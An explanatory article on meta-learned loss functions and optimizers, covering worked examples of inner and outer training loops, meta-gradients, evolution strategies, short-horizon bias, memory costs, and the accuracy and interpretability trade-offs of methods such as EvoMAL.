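# Learned loss functions, update rules and optimizers: what they gain and what they cost in interpretability

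## Which parts of a learning system can be learned instead of designed?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to data. An engineer can make a program that forecasts rain without writing out the rules of the weather. The engineer writes a general-purpose function with many adjustable numbers, then runs a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match recorded examples. People still design this procedure, choosing how to measure an error and how an error should change the numbers.

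Since the late 1980s, some researchers have tried to learn part of that procedure too. They replace a formula that a person wrote with a neural network, and train this network so that the original program learns better. This work is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) places it in a longer trend. Engineers once designed by hand the features that a program extracted from its data. Deep learning made it possible to learn the features together with the model, and meta-learning makes it possible to learn the learning algorithm as well.

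### The parts of a small prediction system

A program might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature at one weather station from today's temperature, pressure and humidity. Its *model* is the function that turns the three readings into a forecast. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between layers. The weights are the model's *parameters*. A network with enough parameters can approximate almost any smooth relation between inputs and outputs, so it is called a *function approximator*.

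The *target* is the value the forecast should have matched, here the temperature the station measured the next day. The *loss* is a formula that compares the forecast with the target and returns one number, larger for a worse forecast. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns the loss into changes in the parameters. Many systems also make *auxiliary predictions*, which are not needed for their own sake. For example, the designer might have the same network forecast tomorrow's pressure because training on that task can improve the internal features the temperature forecast depends on.

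A single training step shows how these fit together. Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts tomorrow's temperature as θ times today's. If θ is 0.8 and today is 10 degrees, the forecast is 8. If the next day is 11 degrees, the squared-error loss is (11 − 8)² = 9. The optimizer uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as θ changes, which by the chain rule is the product of two slopes. The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is 2 × (8 − 11) = −6, and the slope of the forecast with respect to θ is 10. The gradient is therefore −60, so a larger θ would lower the loss. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, multiplies the gradient by a small step size (the *learning rate*) and subtracts the result from θ. At a learning rate of 0.001, θ becomes 0.86, the forecast becomes 8.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real systems do the same for millions of parameters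 and examples.

In all of this, the data determined only θ, and people wrote the rest. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, which discusses image-recognition networks as models of the visual brain, describes the same division, with designers specifying the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture.

Designers chose squared error because it is smooth and its slope shrinks as the forecast approaches the target, so the steps get smaller near the goal. For yes-or-no questions they usually choose *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Someone who forecasts rain may care only about the error rate, meaning how often the program lands on the wrong side of 50 percent, but gradient descent cannot use the error rate. On a rainy day, forecasts of 20 and 40 percent count as equally wrong, so the slope between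 them is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow. Cross-entropy gives it a direction because it falls from 1.61 to 0.92 as the forecast rises from 20 to 40 percent.

The training loss is a stand-in for the measure the user cares about. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, plots both for a simple classifier and finds that they are lowest at different parameter values. This mismatch is one of Raymond's arguments for learning the loss. Another is that designers wrote the standard losses for very broad classes of tasks, while a given system faces one task or a few.

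### The inner loop and the outer loop

A small neural network can replace the forecaster's squared error. It takes the same two inputs, forecast and target, and returns a number. The rest of the training step can stay the same. The optimizer still multiplies two slopes, but the first, formerly 2 × (forecast − target), now comes from the network. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle et al., 2019) trained models this way. The network is a *learned component*, and its weights, φ, are the *meta-parameters*. They start out random, which makes the loss useless for training, so a second, slower training process has to set them.

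That process has two levels. In the *inner loop* the forecaster, now the *base learner*, trains for a number of steps on the learned loss. The *outer loop* then measures how well the base learner performs and adjusts the meta-parameters so that the next round of training should go better. In Bechtle and colleagues' version the base learner then goes back to its starting point and the cycle begins again. The outer loop can find its adjustments by differentiating through the base learner's own updates, or by trying random changes to the meta-parameters and moving towards the ones that scored best. Written out in the manner of Hospedales and colleagues, the two levels are a nested problem:

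- Inner loop: θ\*(φ) is the θ that minimizes L_φ(θ) on the training data.
- Outer loop: φ\* is the φ that minimizes L_meta(θ\*(φ)) on validation data, which the base learner did not train on.

The measure L_meta is the *meta-objective*, and a person still writes it. It is often the same formula that the learned loss replaced. Raymond, for example, typically uses cross-entropy for classification and mean squared error for numerical prediction. Learning a loss can still help, because squared error used as a loss fixes the direction of every training step, while as a meta-objective it only scores the outcome. The learned loss can therefore push the base learner in whatever directions lead to a better final score. If the outer loop uses a search method that needs no derivatives, the meta-objective can even be the error rate, which gradient descent cannot use as a loss.

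The designer's formula therefore remains, but one level up. In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) asks, "Have we then truly gained anything?", since people must now design the outer loop. Kirsch answers that the outer loop can be simple and use data inefficiently, provided that the learning algorithm it produces works for many later tasks. That condition matters, because Hospedales and colleagues warn that learned components commonly overfit to the tasks used in meta-training, especially when there are few of them. A third loop above the second is possible in principle, but someone would have to design it too.

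The same replacement works for other parts of the forecaster. The table, which draws on the survey by Hospedales and colleagues, lists Adam as the most widely used optimizer. Adam is a formula that scales each step using running averages of past gradients.

| Part | Usual choice | Learned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error, cross-entropy | A network that maps forecast and target to a loss value |
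| Targets | Recorded measurements or labels | Labels that the outer loop adjusts |
| Auxiliary predictions | Tasks and weightings that the designer picks | Learned weightings, or a network that generates auxiliary labels |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, Adam | A network that maps gradients to parameter changes |
| Starting parameters | Random numbers | Starting values that the outer loop selects for fast learning |

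The last row differs from the others in how it affects interpretability. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the best-known meta-learning method, searches for starting values from which a model can learn a new task in a few ordinary gradient steps. The loss and the optimizer remain formulas that people wrote. Tuning a learning rate in an outer loop also has little effect on interpretability, since it changes only one number in a readable formula. Ordinary transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and then continue on another, has no outer loop. A learned loss goes further than any of these because part of the training rule now consists of network weights. As Raymond points out, one can also use a learned loss on a model with a different architecture, while learned starting values fit only the architecture they came from.

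The same parts can be learned in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the loss and the optimizer among the components that could be replaced with learned ones. They think this is especially promising in reinforcement learning because training is unstable and many of the algorithms were borrowed from other kinds of learning and fit badly.

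### A short history

The idea goes back at least as far as 1987. Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis of that year, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, so a system should be able to learn its own methods of learning. Schmidhuber conceded that the computers of the day were too weak for it. In the early 1990s Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to learn biologically plausible rules for changing a network's weights, and according to Hospedales and colleagues, the first proposals to train such systems by gradient descent date from 1991. Interest surged with deep learning. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one with an internal memory, to act as an optimizer. Rein Houthooft and colleagues learned a loss for reinforcement learning in 2018, and Bechtle and colleagues extended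 learned losses to both supervised and reinforcement learning in 2019. By 2020 Santiago Gonzalez and Risto Miikkulainen had evolved loss formulas that, according to Raymond, beat cross-entropy on two image-classification tasks. In the same year Kirsch's group and another led by Junhyuk Oh each learned objectives for reinforcement learning that carried over to environments quite unlike those used in meta-training.

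### Four tests of understanding

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's losses were formulas, while Bechtle and colleagues' was a network. A *symbolic component* is a formula or short program that a person can read, even if a computer search found it. A *black-box component* has no exact description other than its weights. Most published work uses black boxes, largely because they are easier to search for. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so gradients can guide the outer loop. A formula changes in jumps, so the search has to try candidates one after another. Goldie and colleagues report that the search behind Lion, a symbolic optimizer, evaluated 30,000 functions in a single run. Symbolic components are harder to find but may work on a wider range of tasks.

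Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain why the choice matters for understanding a system. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and no one can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Practitioners do understand the loss, the learning rule and the architecture. These fit into small equations, and knowing them lets people alter the system and build new ones. A black-box loss replaces one of those equations with another set of trained weights.

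How much understanding is lost when a learned component replaces a designed one depends on what "understanding" means. It could mean being able to read the component, prove something about it, predict what changing it would do, or say what its outputs mean.

Squared error is easy to write down, analyze and interpret. Its formula takes up half a line. To see which forecast it rewards, suppose that rain has a true probability p and the program states a probability a. The expected squared error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², and its slope with respect to a is 2(a − p), which is zero only where a equals p. The program therefore does best by stating the true probability, and a loss with that property is called a *proper loss*. The effect of changing the loss is also easy to work out. The best single forecast for a group of similar days is their mean under squared error and their median under absolute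 error. If the station recorded 10, 11, 12, 13 and, because of a faulty thermometer, 34 degrees, the best forecast is 16 under squared error and 12 under absolute error. The loss values are easy to interpret too, since a squared error of 9 means the forecast missed by three degrees.

Squared error makes the goal of training clear, but it does not make the training process transparent. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to this process often do not understand how a network's weights evolve, and they attribute this to the complexity of the training dynamics.

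Suppose the replacement network has two hidden layers of 40 units each. It then has 1,801 adjustable numbers, too many to understand by reading them. But it has only two inputs, so a person can plot its output as a surface and see roughly where it is lowest. That makes it about the easiest kind of black box to interpret. Plotting the whole function this way doesn't work for networks with many more inputs, such as OPEN, a learned optimizer that Goldie and colleagues study, which takes a dozen.

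Properties of a learned loss are harder to prove. A standard network doesn't guarantee that its lowest output falls where forecast and target agree, let alone that the loss is proper. Designers can build in some guarantees. Learned Policy Optimisation, a learned part of a reinforcement-learning loss, leaves out the constant terms in its network and sets negative outputs to zero, so its penalty is never negative and is zero when the program's behaviour has not changed. These constraints don't determine the rest of the penalty's shape. The practical way to find the effect of halving one of the 1,801 numbers in the forecaster's loss is to train new forecasters and measure them.

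Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss, so adding 100 to every output of the loss network would not change the training. An output of 9 therefore doesn't represent an amount of anything. A falling learned loss also doesn't show by itself that the forecasts are improving, so someone has to check by measuring the error in degrees.

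## How is a loss function learned?

A learned loss can only be judged by how well a model performs after training on it, because there are no known correct loss values for the loss network to learn from. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* computes a gradient from that performance, using a procedure short enough to follow by hand.

### One turn of the two loops

For prediction tasks, the loss network computes L_φ(y, ŷ) from the target y and the forecast ŷ = f_θ(x). For control tasks, Bechtle and colleagues give it the state of the environment, the action the program took, the probability the program assigned to it, and the goal. The output layer cannot return a negative number. In *Online Loss Function Learning*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that this kind of output layer tends to produce losses with large flat regions, where a bad forecast and a worse one get the same value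 and the gradient gives no direction.

In the inner loop the base learner takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate α:

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L_φ(y, f_θ(x))/∂θ

The meta-objective here is the squared error of the new forecast, ŷ′ = f_θ′(x):

L_meta = (y − ŷ′)²

The meta-parameters φ do not appear in this formula, but θ′ depends on them, because a different loss would have produced a different step. The chain rule follows that dependence back:

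dL_meta/dφ = (∂L_meta/∂ŷ′) · (∂ŷ′/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂φ)

The first two factors are the two slopes of any training step, and only the slope of θ′ with respect to φ is new. The method treats the old θ as fixed, so φ can affect θ′ only through the gradient that the inner step subtracted:

∂θ′/∂φ = −α · ∂²L_φ/∂φ∂θ

This second derivative measures how much the inner gradient would change if the loss network's weights changed slightly. The whole product is the meta-gradient. When the outer loop subtracts a small multiple of it from φ, the next inner step points more towards a lower squared error, or goes further in that direction.

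The full algorithm is as follows.

1. Give the loss network random weights φ.
2. Give the base learner random parameters θ.
3. Draw a batch of inputs and targets from the training task and compute the forecasts.
4. Compute the learned loss and take one gradient step from θ to θ′, keeping a record of the computation.
5. Compute new forecasts with θ′ and score them with the meta-objective.
6. Compute the meta-gradient through the recorded step and update φ with it.
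7. Repeat from step 3 with the new parameters, and go back to step 2 after a set number of inner steps. Stop when the score no longer improves.
8. At test time, freeze φ and train a new model on the learned loss by ordinary gradient descent. This stage needs no meta-objective and no second derivatives.

One could also take several inner steps before each update of φ and differentiate through all of them, but Bechtle and colleagues found that updating φ after every inner step worked better.

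### A worked example

In a simple example, the model ŷ = wx has one parameter, w, which starts at 0. There is one training example, x = 1 and y = 2, and the inner step size α is 0.1. The learned loss is φ(ŷ − y)² rather than a network, and its single meta-parameter φ starts at 1.

The slope of the learned loss with respect to w is 2φ(w − 2), which is −4φ at w = 0. The inner step therefore gives w′ = 0.1 × 4φ = 0.4φ. With φ = 1, w′ is 0.4 and the meta-objective is (2 − 0.4)² = 2.56, down from 4 before the step.

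The slope of the meta-objective with respect to the new forecast is 2 × (0.4 − 2) = −3.2. The slope of the forecast with respect to w′ is x, or 1, and the slope of w′ = 0.4φ with respect to φ is 0.4. The meta-gradient is the product of these three slopes, −1.28, so a larger φ would lower the meta-objective. An outer step of size 1 raises φ to 2.28. With w reset to 0, the next inner step reaches 0.912 and the meta-objective falls to about 1.18.

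| φ | w after one inner step | Meta-objective | Learned loss at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 2.28 | 0.912 | 1.18 | 9.12 |
| 3.15 | 1.26 | 0.55 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

Each outer step moves φ 32 percent of the remaining distance to 5, the value at which a single inner step reaches the answer. Above 5, the inner step overshoots, and at φ = 10 it ends up as far from the answer as it began.

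The learned loss differs from squared error only in steepness. It still ranks forecasts the same way and has its minimum at ŷ = 2. The inner step depends on the product of α and φ and reaches the target whenever that product is 0.5, so φ acts as part of the step size. The loss values therefore no longer measure error alone. The model at w = 0 is equally wrong in every row of the table, but its loss rises from 4 to 40. The loss is also fitted to the conditions of its meta-training. With a learning rate of 0.5, the φ = 5 loss would take w from 0 to 10 in the first step, and every further step would multiply the error by four.

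Learned losses also change the effective learning rate in real systems. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022), which evolves readable loss formulas, varied the base learning rate to test how much of the gain came from this effect. At a small base rate, the learned loss beat the hand-written one by an artificially large margin because it effectively raised the rate. When the researchers tuned the base rate beforehand, most of the remaining gain had some other cause. *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* (2024) describes a system that learns the loss, the optimizer and the starting parameters together. The system also ends up setting a separate learning rate for each layer, although it was not explicitly designed to do so.

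### Results, and what extra information can add

Bechtle and colleagues meta-trained a loss on a single sine curve and then used it to fit ten others with different heights and shifts. The learned loss gave lower errors than squared error after the same number of steps. But both losses used a learning rate of 0.001, and nobody tuned the rate for squared error, so the improvement may have come from the learned loss being steeper rather than better shaped.

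The reinforcement-learning tests compared the learned loss with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard hand-written algorithm, on a simulated two-joint arm and a simulated four-legged walker. The learned loss needed about a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80 percent of task performance. It also trained policies (the networks that choose the actions) with more or fewer layers than the one used in meta-training, with only mild differences in performance.

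The more unusual experiments put extra information into the meta-objective. Only meta-training uses the meta-objective, so it can include information that won't be available later. Bechtle and colleagues write the meta-objective as β(y − ŷ′)² + γL_extra, where β and γ are weights and L_extra is a penalty based on the extra information. In some experiments, L_extra was the entire meta-objective.

The simplest case is fitting the frequency ω of a wave, ŷ = sin(ωx), to data from a wave of frequency ν. Squared error works poorly here because the two waves can drift out of step and then back into step as ω moves towards ν, so the loss surface has many dips where gradient descent gets stuck. The experimenters knew ν during meta-training, so they scored each inner step by (ω′ − ν)², where ω′ is the updated frequency. The loss network received only y and ŷ, but it learned a surface with a single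 valley leading to the right frequency. Models trained on this surface reached that frequency without being given ν.

They did the same with three other kinds of information:

- **The physics of a robot arm.** The base learner predicted the forces needed to move an arm, and a simulator supplied the arm's true inertia matrix during meta-training. The resulting loss beat squared error on both arms they tried. A loss learned without the matrix did worse than squared error on one arm, and on the other it learned faster but ended at the same accuracy.
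- **Intermediate goals.** An underpowered car must climb a steep hill, and heading straight for the top fails. With intermediate positions in the meta-objective, the learned loss trained the car to reach the top in a few updates. Without them it failed, as did a classical trajectory optimizer.
- **Expert demonstrations.** They supplied expert movements towards four targets. The learned loss then trained an arm to reach new targets better than direct imitation of the experts did.

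These gains make the loss harder to interpret. Unlike squared error, a loss shaped by a robot arm's inertia matrix contains facts about the arm, but those facts are spread over the weights of a network whose only visible inputs are a target and a prediction.

### Learning a loss without derivatives

The meta-gradient requires a derivative at every link between φ and the score. In reinforcement learning the natural score is the total reward (the *return*) that a policy earns after training, and the environment usually supplies no derivatives. Bechtle and colleagues got around this with a learned model of the environment, or with a substitute objective that can be differentiated. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), by Houthooft and colleagues, instead uses evolution strategies, a search by random changes to φ that needs only the scores:

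∇_φ E[F(φ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[F(φ + σε) · ε]

Here F is the score, ε is a random vector drawn from a normal distribution, σ sets the size of the perturbation, and E is the average over many draws.

The worked example shows why this gives a gradient, using φ = 1, σ = 0.1 and the two perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1. At φ = 1.1 the inner step gives w = 0.44 and a meta-objective of 2.4336, and at φ = 0.9 it gives w = 0.36 and 2.6896. Multiplying each meta-objective by its ε and averaging gives (2.4336 − 2.6896)/2 = −0.128. Dividing by σ gives −1.28, the same gradient as the chain rule. Two trials are enough for one meta-parameter, but a loss network has hundreds or thousands, and each trial tests only one random direction among them.

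Each trial is also a complete training run. *Evolved Policy Gradients* tested 64 perturbed losses at a time on 256 parallel workers, four per loss. Each worker trained a policy from scratch in a random environment, such as a hopping robot with random gravity, friction and body mass, and recorded the policy's final return. Averaging over four environments made it less likely that a loss would score well just because its environment was easy. Learning one loss function took 5,000 rounds, or 1.28 million training runs.

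The loss is also more complicated than the one in the sine experiments. It keeps a record of the policy's most recent 512 or 1,024 steps. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters along this record, compress it into 32 numbers. A small dense network combines these with the current state, the action and the policy's output to compute the loss. A memory unit holds information for longer than the record does, and gradient descent updates it together with the policy. A random loss would train nothing, so the search began with PPO's loss and switched gradually to the learned one over the first 500 rounds.

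Policies trained on the finished loss learned faster than PPO and earned higher returns in every environment tested. In several environments, the learned loss worked without receiving the reward at test time, because it could infer the task from the policy's movements. However, Houthooft and colleagues tuned PPO only moderately and say that it struggles with so few samples per update. The gradients of the two losses had a rank correlation of about 0.5, so the learned loss was related to PPO's but not the same. In a task that randomly rewarded hopping forwards or backwards, the learned loss led the robot to try both directions before settling on one, while PPO often got stuck.

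The researchers also tested how well the loss generalized. After meta-training only with goals to the right of a simulated ant, it could train new ants to walk to goals on the left. Ants trained with RL², a method that learns a policy directly, kept walking right. But when a loss meta-trained on runs of 128 policy updates was used in longer runs, performance declined past that point and eventually collapsed. Starting some meta-training runs from partly trained policies fixed this. OpenAI, where Houthooft worked, wrote that the method "gains on performance by losing on generality", since a loss evolved for walking ants would probably be useless for a video game, while PPO's loss works for both.

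### Memory, short horizons and exploding gradients

Evolution strategies need many training runs. Differentiating through training instead needs a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate results of every inner step. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that a plain implementation with T inner steps needs memory proportional to T × (A + P + S), where A is the size of the network's intermediate outputs, P that of its parameters and S that of the optimizer's running averages. A standard technique called checkpointing lowers this to A + T × (P + S) by recomputing the intermediate outputs when they are needed. Even then, a model with a billion parameters trained with Adam has to store three billion numbers per step, one billion parameters and two billion running averages. At four bytes each, they take up 12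 gigabytes, so a thousand inner steps would need 12 terabytes.

Researchers therefore usually score the base learner after a few steps and hope that the result holds for longer training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed why it often doesn't in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. If the loss surface is like a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the minimum, noisy gradients make the parameters bounce between the sides. A smaller step size reduces the bouncing and lowers the loss at once, but it also slows progress along the floor. When the outer loop is scored after only a few steps, the immediate drop in loss outweighs the slower progress, so it selects step sizes that are too small for long training.

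Wu and colleagues measured this on an artificial problem with 1,000 dimensions. After 250 steps, a schedule of step sizes optimized for the final result reached a loss of 4.25, while one that chose the best step size for each next step reached 63.86. They also fitted schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The training loss after 20,000 steps was more than a thousand times higher with a horizon of 100 steps than with a horizon of 20,000, although the error rates differed much less. The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. The worked example has neither, so its best value for one step, φ = 5, is also the best for any number of steps.

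These experiments adjusted step sizes, but a learned loss can incorporate a step size, so it has the same weakness. Raymond and colleagues report that losses learned over short horizons do well early in training and poorly near the end. Evolved losses have this problem too, because their searches usually score candidates after 1,000 steps or fewer. But removing the bias does not always help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short horizons with differentiation through an entire shortened training run. The full horizon gave much better results on small tabular datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

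Longer horizons have their own problem, which the worked example does show. The meta-gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. Each inner step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2φ, so after 100 steps the meta-objective is 4(1 − 0.2φ)²⁰⁰ and its slope is −160(1 − 0.2φ)¹⁹⁹. At φ = 1 the slope is about −10⁻¹⁷, far too small to learn from, and at φ = 11 it is about 10¹⁸. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the general version. The meta-gradient contains a product of one term, I − αH, per step, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If these terms stretch some direction, the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

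In neural networks the meta-objective also becomes jagged. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed, and ended up with drastically different networks. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) found the same kind of jagged surface when differentiating through a learned optimizer, also without randomness. On such a surface, a correct derivative can be useless for predicting the meta-objective more than a tiny distance away. Engineers often cap the size of gradients, but *PIPPS* (2019) points out that this only prevents large steps and does not help if the gradient's direction has become random.

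Evolution strategies work better because they average the score over a neighbourhood of φ, which smooths the surface. Metz and colleagues compared the variance of the two kinds of gradient estimate. Early in meta-training, the variance from backpropagation was about five orders of magnitude lower. Later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the variance from evolution strategies had stayed constant. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with lower variance, which let them meta-train through 10,000 inner steps. Evolution strategies still give biased estimates when the horizon is short. In *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023), the ordinary version failed when a 5,000-step training run was split into ten-step windows. An existing correction for the bias made the estimates too noisy, and the paper's own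 variant did much better than either.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to reduce memory use while keeping gradients exact. Standard software computes products with the matrix of second derivatives by running one backward pass through another, and it stores the intermediate results of both. Kemaev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the symmetry of this matrix to compute the same products in a forward pass that stores far less. In tests on language models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, this cut the memory for intermediate results by more than 90 percent in the best cases, and the running time by up to 25 percent. The method still stores a copy of the parameters for each inner step, and the main comparison used only two to eight inner steps.

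*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes gradients through whole training runs. Its algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states of the model and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For T steps, it stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times, for a k the user chooses. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 stored states and three runs. The gradients are exact, but for ordinary training routines they were often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the routine, for example by using wider networks and scaling down the final layer's output, until small changes in the settings had more predictable effects. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. They used the method to choose training data and learning rates, not to learn a loss network.

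Truncation also remains in use. *PERK* (2025), a method for reasoning over long texts with language models, runs every inner step but differentiates through only the last few, which makes the meta-gradients slightly less accurate. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, show that leaving the early steps out of the differentiation can even make the gradient more accurate when the inner loop converges to a single solution. In such loops, the error of the derivative can rise before it falls, because early steps contribute derivatives taken far from the solution. Omitting those steps reduces the error and saves memory, and starting each inner loop from the previous solution has a similar effect. The proofs assume that every inner step brings the parameters closer to that solution, which training a deep network does not guarantee. *BROS* (2026) saves memory by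 working in randomly chosen subspaces of the parameters, and its convergence proof so far covers only plain stochastic gradient descent.

*Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions*, published in a journal in October 2025 by Raymond and colleagues, addresses the short horizon by updating the loss throughout training. The method first learns a loss over 2,500 outer steps, using an approach like that of Bechtle and colleagues. It then updates that loss after every step of the real training run, so the loss can adapt as training progresses. Each update still looks only one step ahead, and Wu and colleagues had found that step sizes adjusted during training with a five-step horizon shrank too quickly. Raymond and colleagues nevertheless report better results than with cross-entropy or a frozen learned loss across their tests. The adaptive loss is harder to inspect because its shape and scale change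 during training, and a plot shows it at only one step.

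## What do learned losses gain in supervised prediction?

Researchers have tested learned losses mostly on image classification, where these losses usually lower the error rate by about one percentage point or less compared with a well-tuned cross-entropy baseline. The gains shrink or disappear on harder datasets and only sometimes carry over to new datasets. When the learned loss is a formula, researchers can sometimes work out why it helps, and one such explanation led to a new hand-written method.

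### From evolved formulas to EvoMAL

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's first method, Genetic Loss-function Optimization (GLO), represented a loss as a tree of mathematical operations. It evolved a population of trees by recombining and mutating them, then tuned each formula's coefficients with a second evolutionary search. Running one search inside another took a lot of computation. According to *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, GLO needed 11,120 shortened training runs and about 171 days of GPU time for one fairly small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories.

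Their next method, TaylorGLO, writes the loss as a third-order Taylor polynomial, a weighted sum of terms up to the third power, and searches only for the weights, not the structure. This takes much less compute, and a person can still read the result. But the designer chooses the form in advance, and a cubic can only approximate a function such as a logarithm.

EvoMAL (Evolved Model-Agnostic Loss), the method that Raymond and three co-workers introduced in 2022, searches for the structure again but tunes the coefficients with meta-gradients:

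1. Generate 25 random trees from twelve operations, such as multiplication, logarithm and square root. The leaves are the forecast, the target and the constants 1 and −1. If a tree lacks the forecast or the target, replace a random leaf with an operation that uses both. In early generations, more than half the trees often need this repair.
2. Put an adjustable weight, initially close to 1, on every connection in the tree. The formula is now a very small network. Tune its weights with 250 meta-gradient steps, each of which usually looks one inner step ahead.
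3. Train a new base learner on each tuned loss for 500 steps and record its error rate.
4. Recombine and mutate the better trees, keep the best unchanged, and repeat for 50 generations.

Quick checks remove duplicates and unpromising candidates, so only about a quarter of each generation reaches the third step. On a network from the same family as the one GLO used, the whole search took about 1.7 GPU days, a hundredth of GLO's time.

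### How large the gains are

The EvoMAL paper compares its formulas with cross-entropy, TaylorGLO and the loss network of Bechtle and colleagues. It reports averages over five runs of each method, with a separate loss learned for each pair of dataset and network. The table shows some of the average test error rates, in percent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

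| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Loss network | TaylorGLO | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.03 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 15.44 | 14.50 | 14.99 | 14.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.58 | 5.84 | 5.46 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet | 6.61 | 6.60 | 6.60 | 6.55 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 5.48 | 5.49 | 4.93 | 4.84 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 3.40 | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.29 |
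| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 22.93 | 22.99 | 23.47 | 22.76 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 25.27 | 27.92 | 30.64 | 26.64 |

The largest gain, on ResNet-18, is about 130 more correct labels on 10,000 test images. But on CIFAR-100, EvoMAL's lead of 0.17 points with WideResNet is smaller than the variation between its own runs, and with PyramidNet every learned loss did worse than cross-entropy.

Results on numerical prediction were just as uneven. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, EvoMAL cut the mean squared error by about a quarter, from 0.233 to 0.172. On Boston Housing it did no better than the squared-error loss. The loss network did worse than the squared-error loss on all three numerical datasets.

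Earlier papers reported that learned losses improved accuracy by up to five points. The EvoMAL paper compared learned losses with baselines whose learning rate and number of training steps were heavily tuned, and did not find gains of that size. It suggests that part of the earlier improvement came from learned losses implicitly tuning the training process, which an engineer could have done by hand.

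The learned losses also take time to find. On a single GPU, learning a loss for ResNet-18 took 36 minutes with the loss network, 9 hours with TaylorGLO and 54 hours with EvoMAL. TaylorGLO achieved most of EvoMAL's improvement on ResNet-18 in a sixth of the time. A 54-hour search that gains one point of accuracy is easier to justify if the loss can be reused elsewhere.

To test whether the learned losses transfer to another dataset, the researchers took the best of the five losses that each method had learned on CIFAR-10 and used it to train the same kind of network on CIFAR-100. EvoMAL's formulas beat cross-entropy on five of seven networks, but by more than a quarter of a percentage point on only two. The error fell from 24.7 to 23.3 percent with ResNet-18 and from 22.9 to 22.4 percent with WideResNet. The formulas did worse than cross-entropy with AlexNet and VGG-16, although both networks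 had clearly benefited on CIFAR-10. The researchers take this as a sign that the formulas overfitted to CIFAR-10.

The loss networks transferred less reliably than the formulas. With ResNet-18, the transferred loss network raised the error rate to 60 percent, a worse failure than any formula had in these tests. But it beat cross-entropy on two of the seven networks and was the best method on one of them, PreResNet, so a formula doesn't always generalize better than a loss network.

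The experiments tested each loss only with the architecture it was learned on, so they don't show how well a loss transfers between architectures. Oddly, the WideResNet formula learned on CIFAR-10 did better on CIFAR-100 than formulas learned on CIFAR-100 itself (22.4 against 22.8 percent error). Choosing the best of five losses may explain some of this. It may also be easier to tell good losses from bad ones on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset.

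### A discovered formula, term by term

One loss that EvoMAL found for classification has this general form:

M(y, p) = φ₀ · |log(φ₁ · (y · p + ε))|

Here p is the probability that the network gives to a category, and y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for all others.

- **y · p** picks out the probability of the correct category. For every other category the product is zero, so the loss is a constant and has no effect on training.
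- **ε** is a tiny number, 0.0000001, that keeps the logarithm finite when the product is zero.
- **log** makes the loss rise steeply as the probability of the correct category approaches zero, as in cross-entropy.
- **φ₀** scales the whole loss, so under plain gradient descent it acts as part of the learning rate.
- **φ₁** shifts the point at which the logarithm is zero.
- **The vertical bars** take the absolute value, so the loss rises again on the far side of that point.

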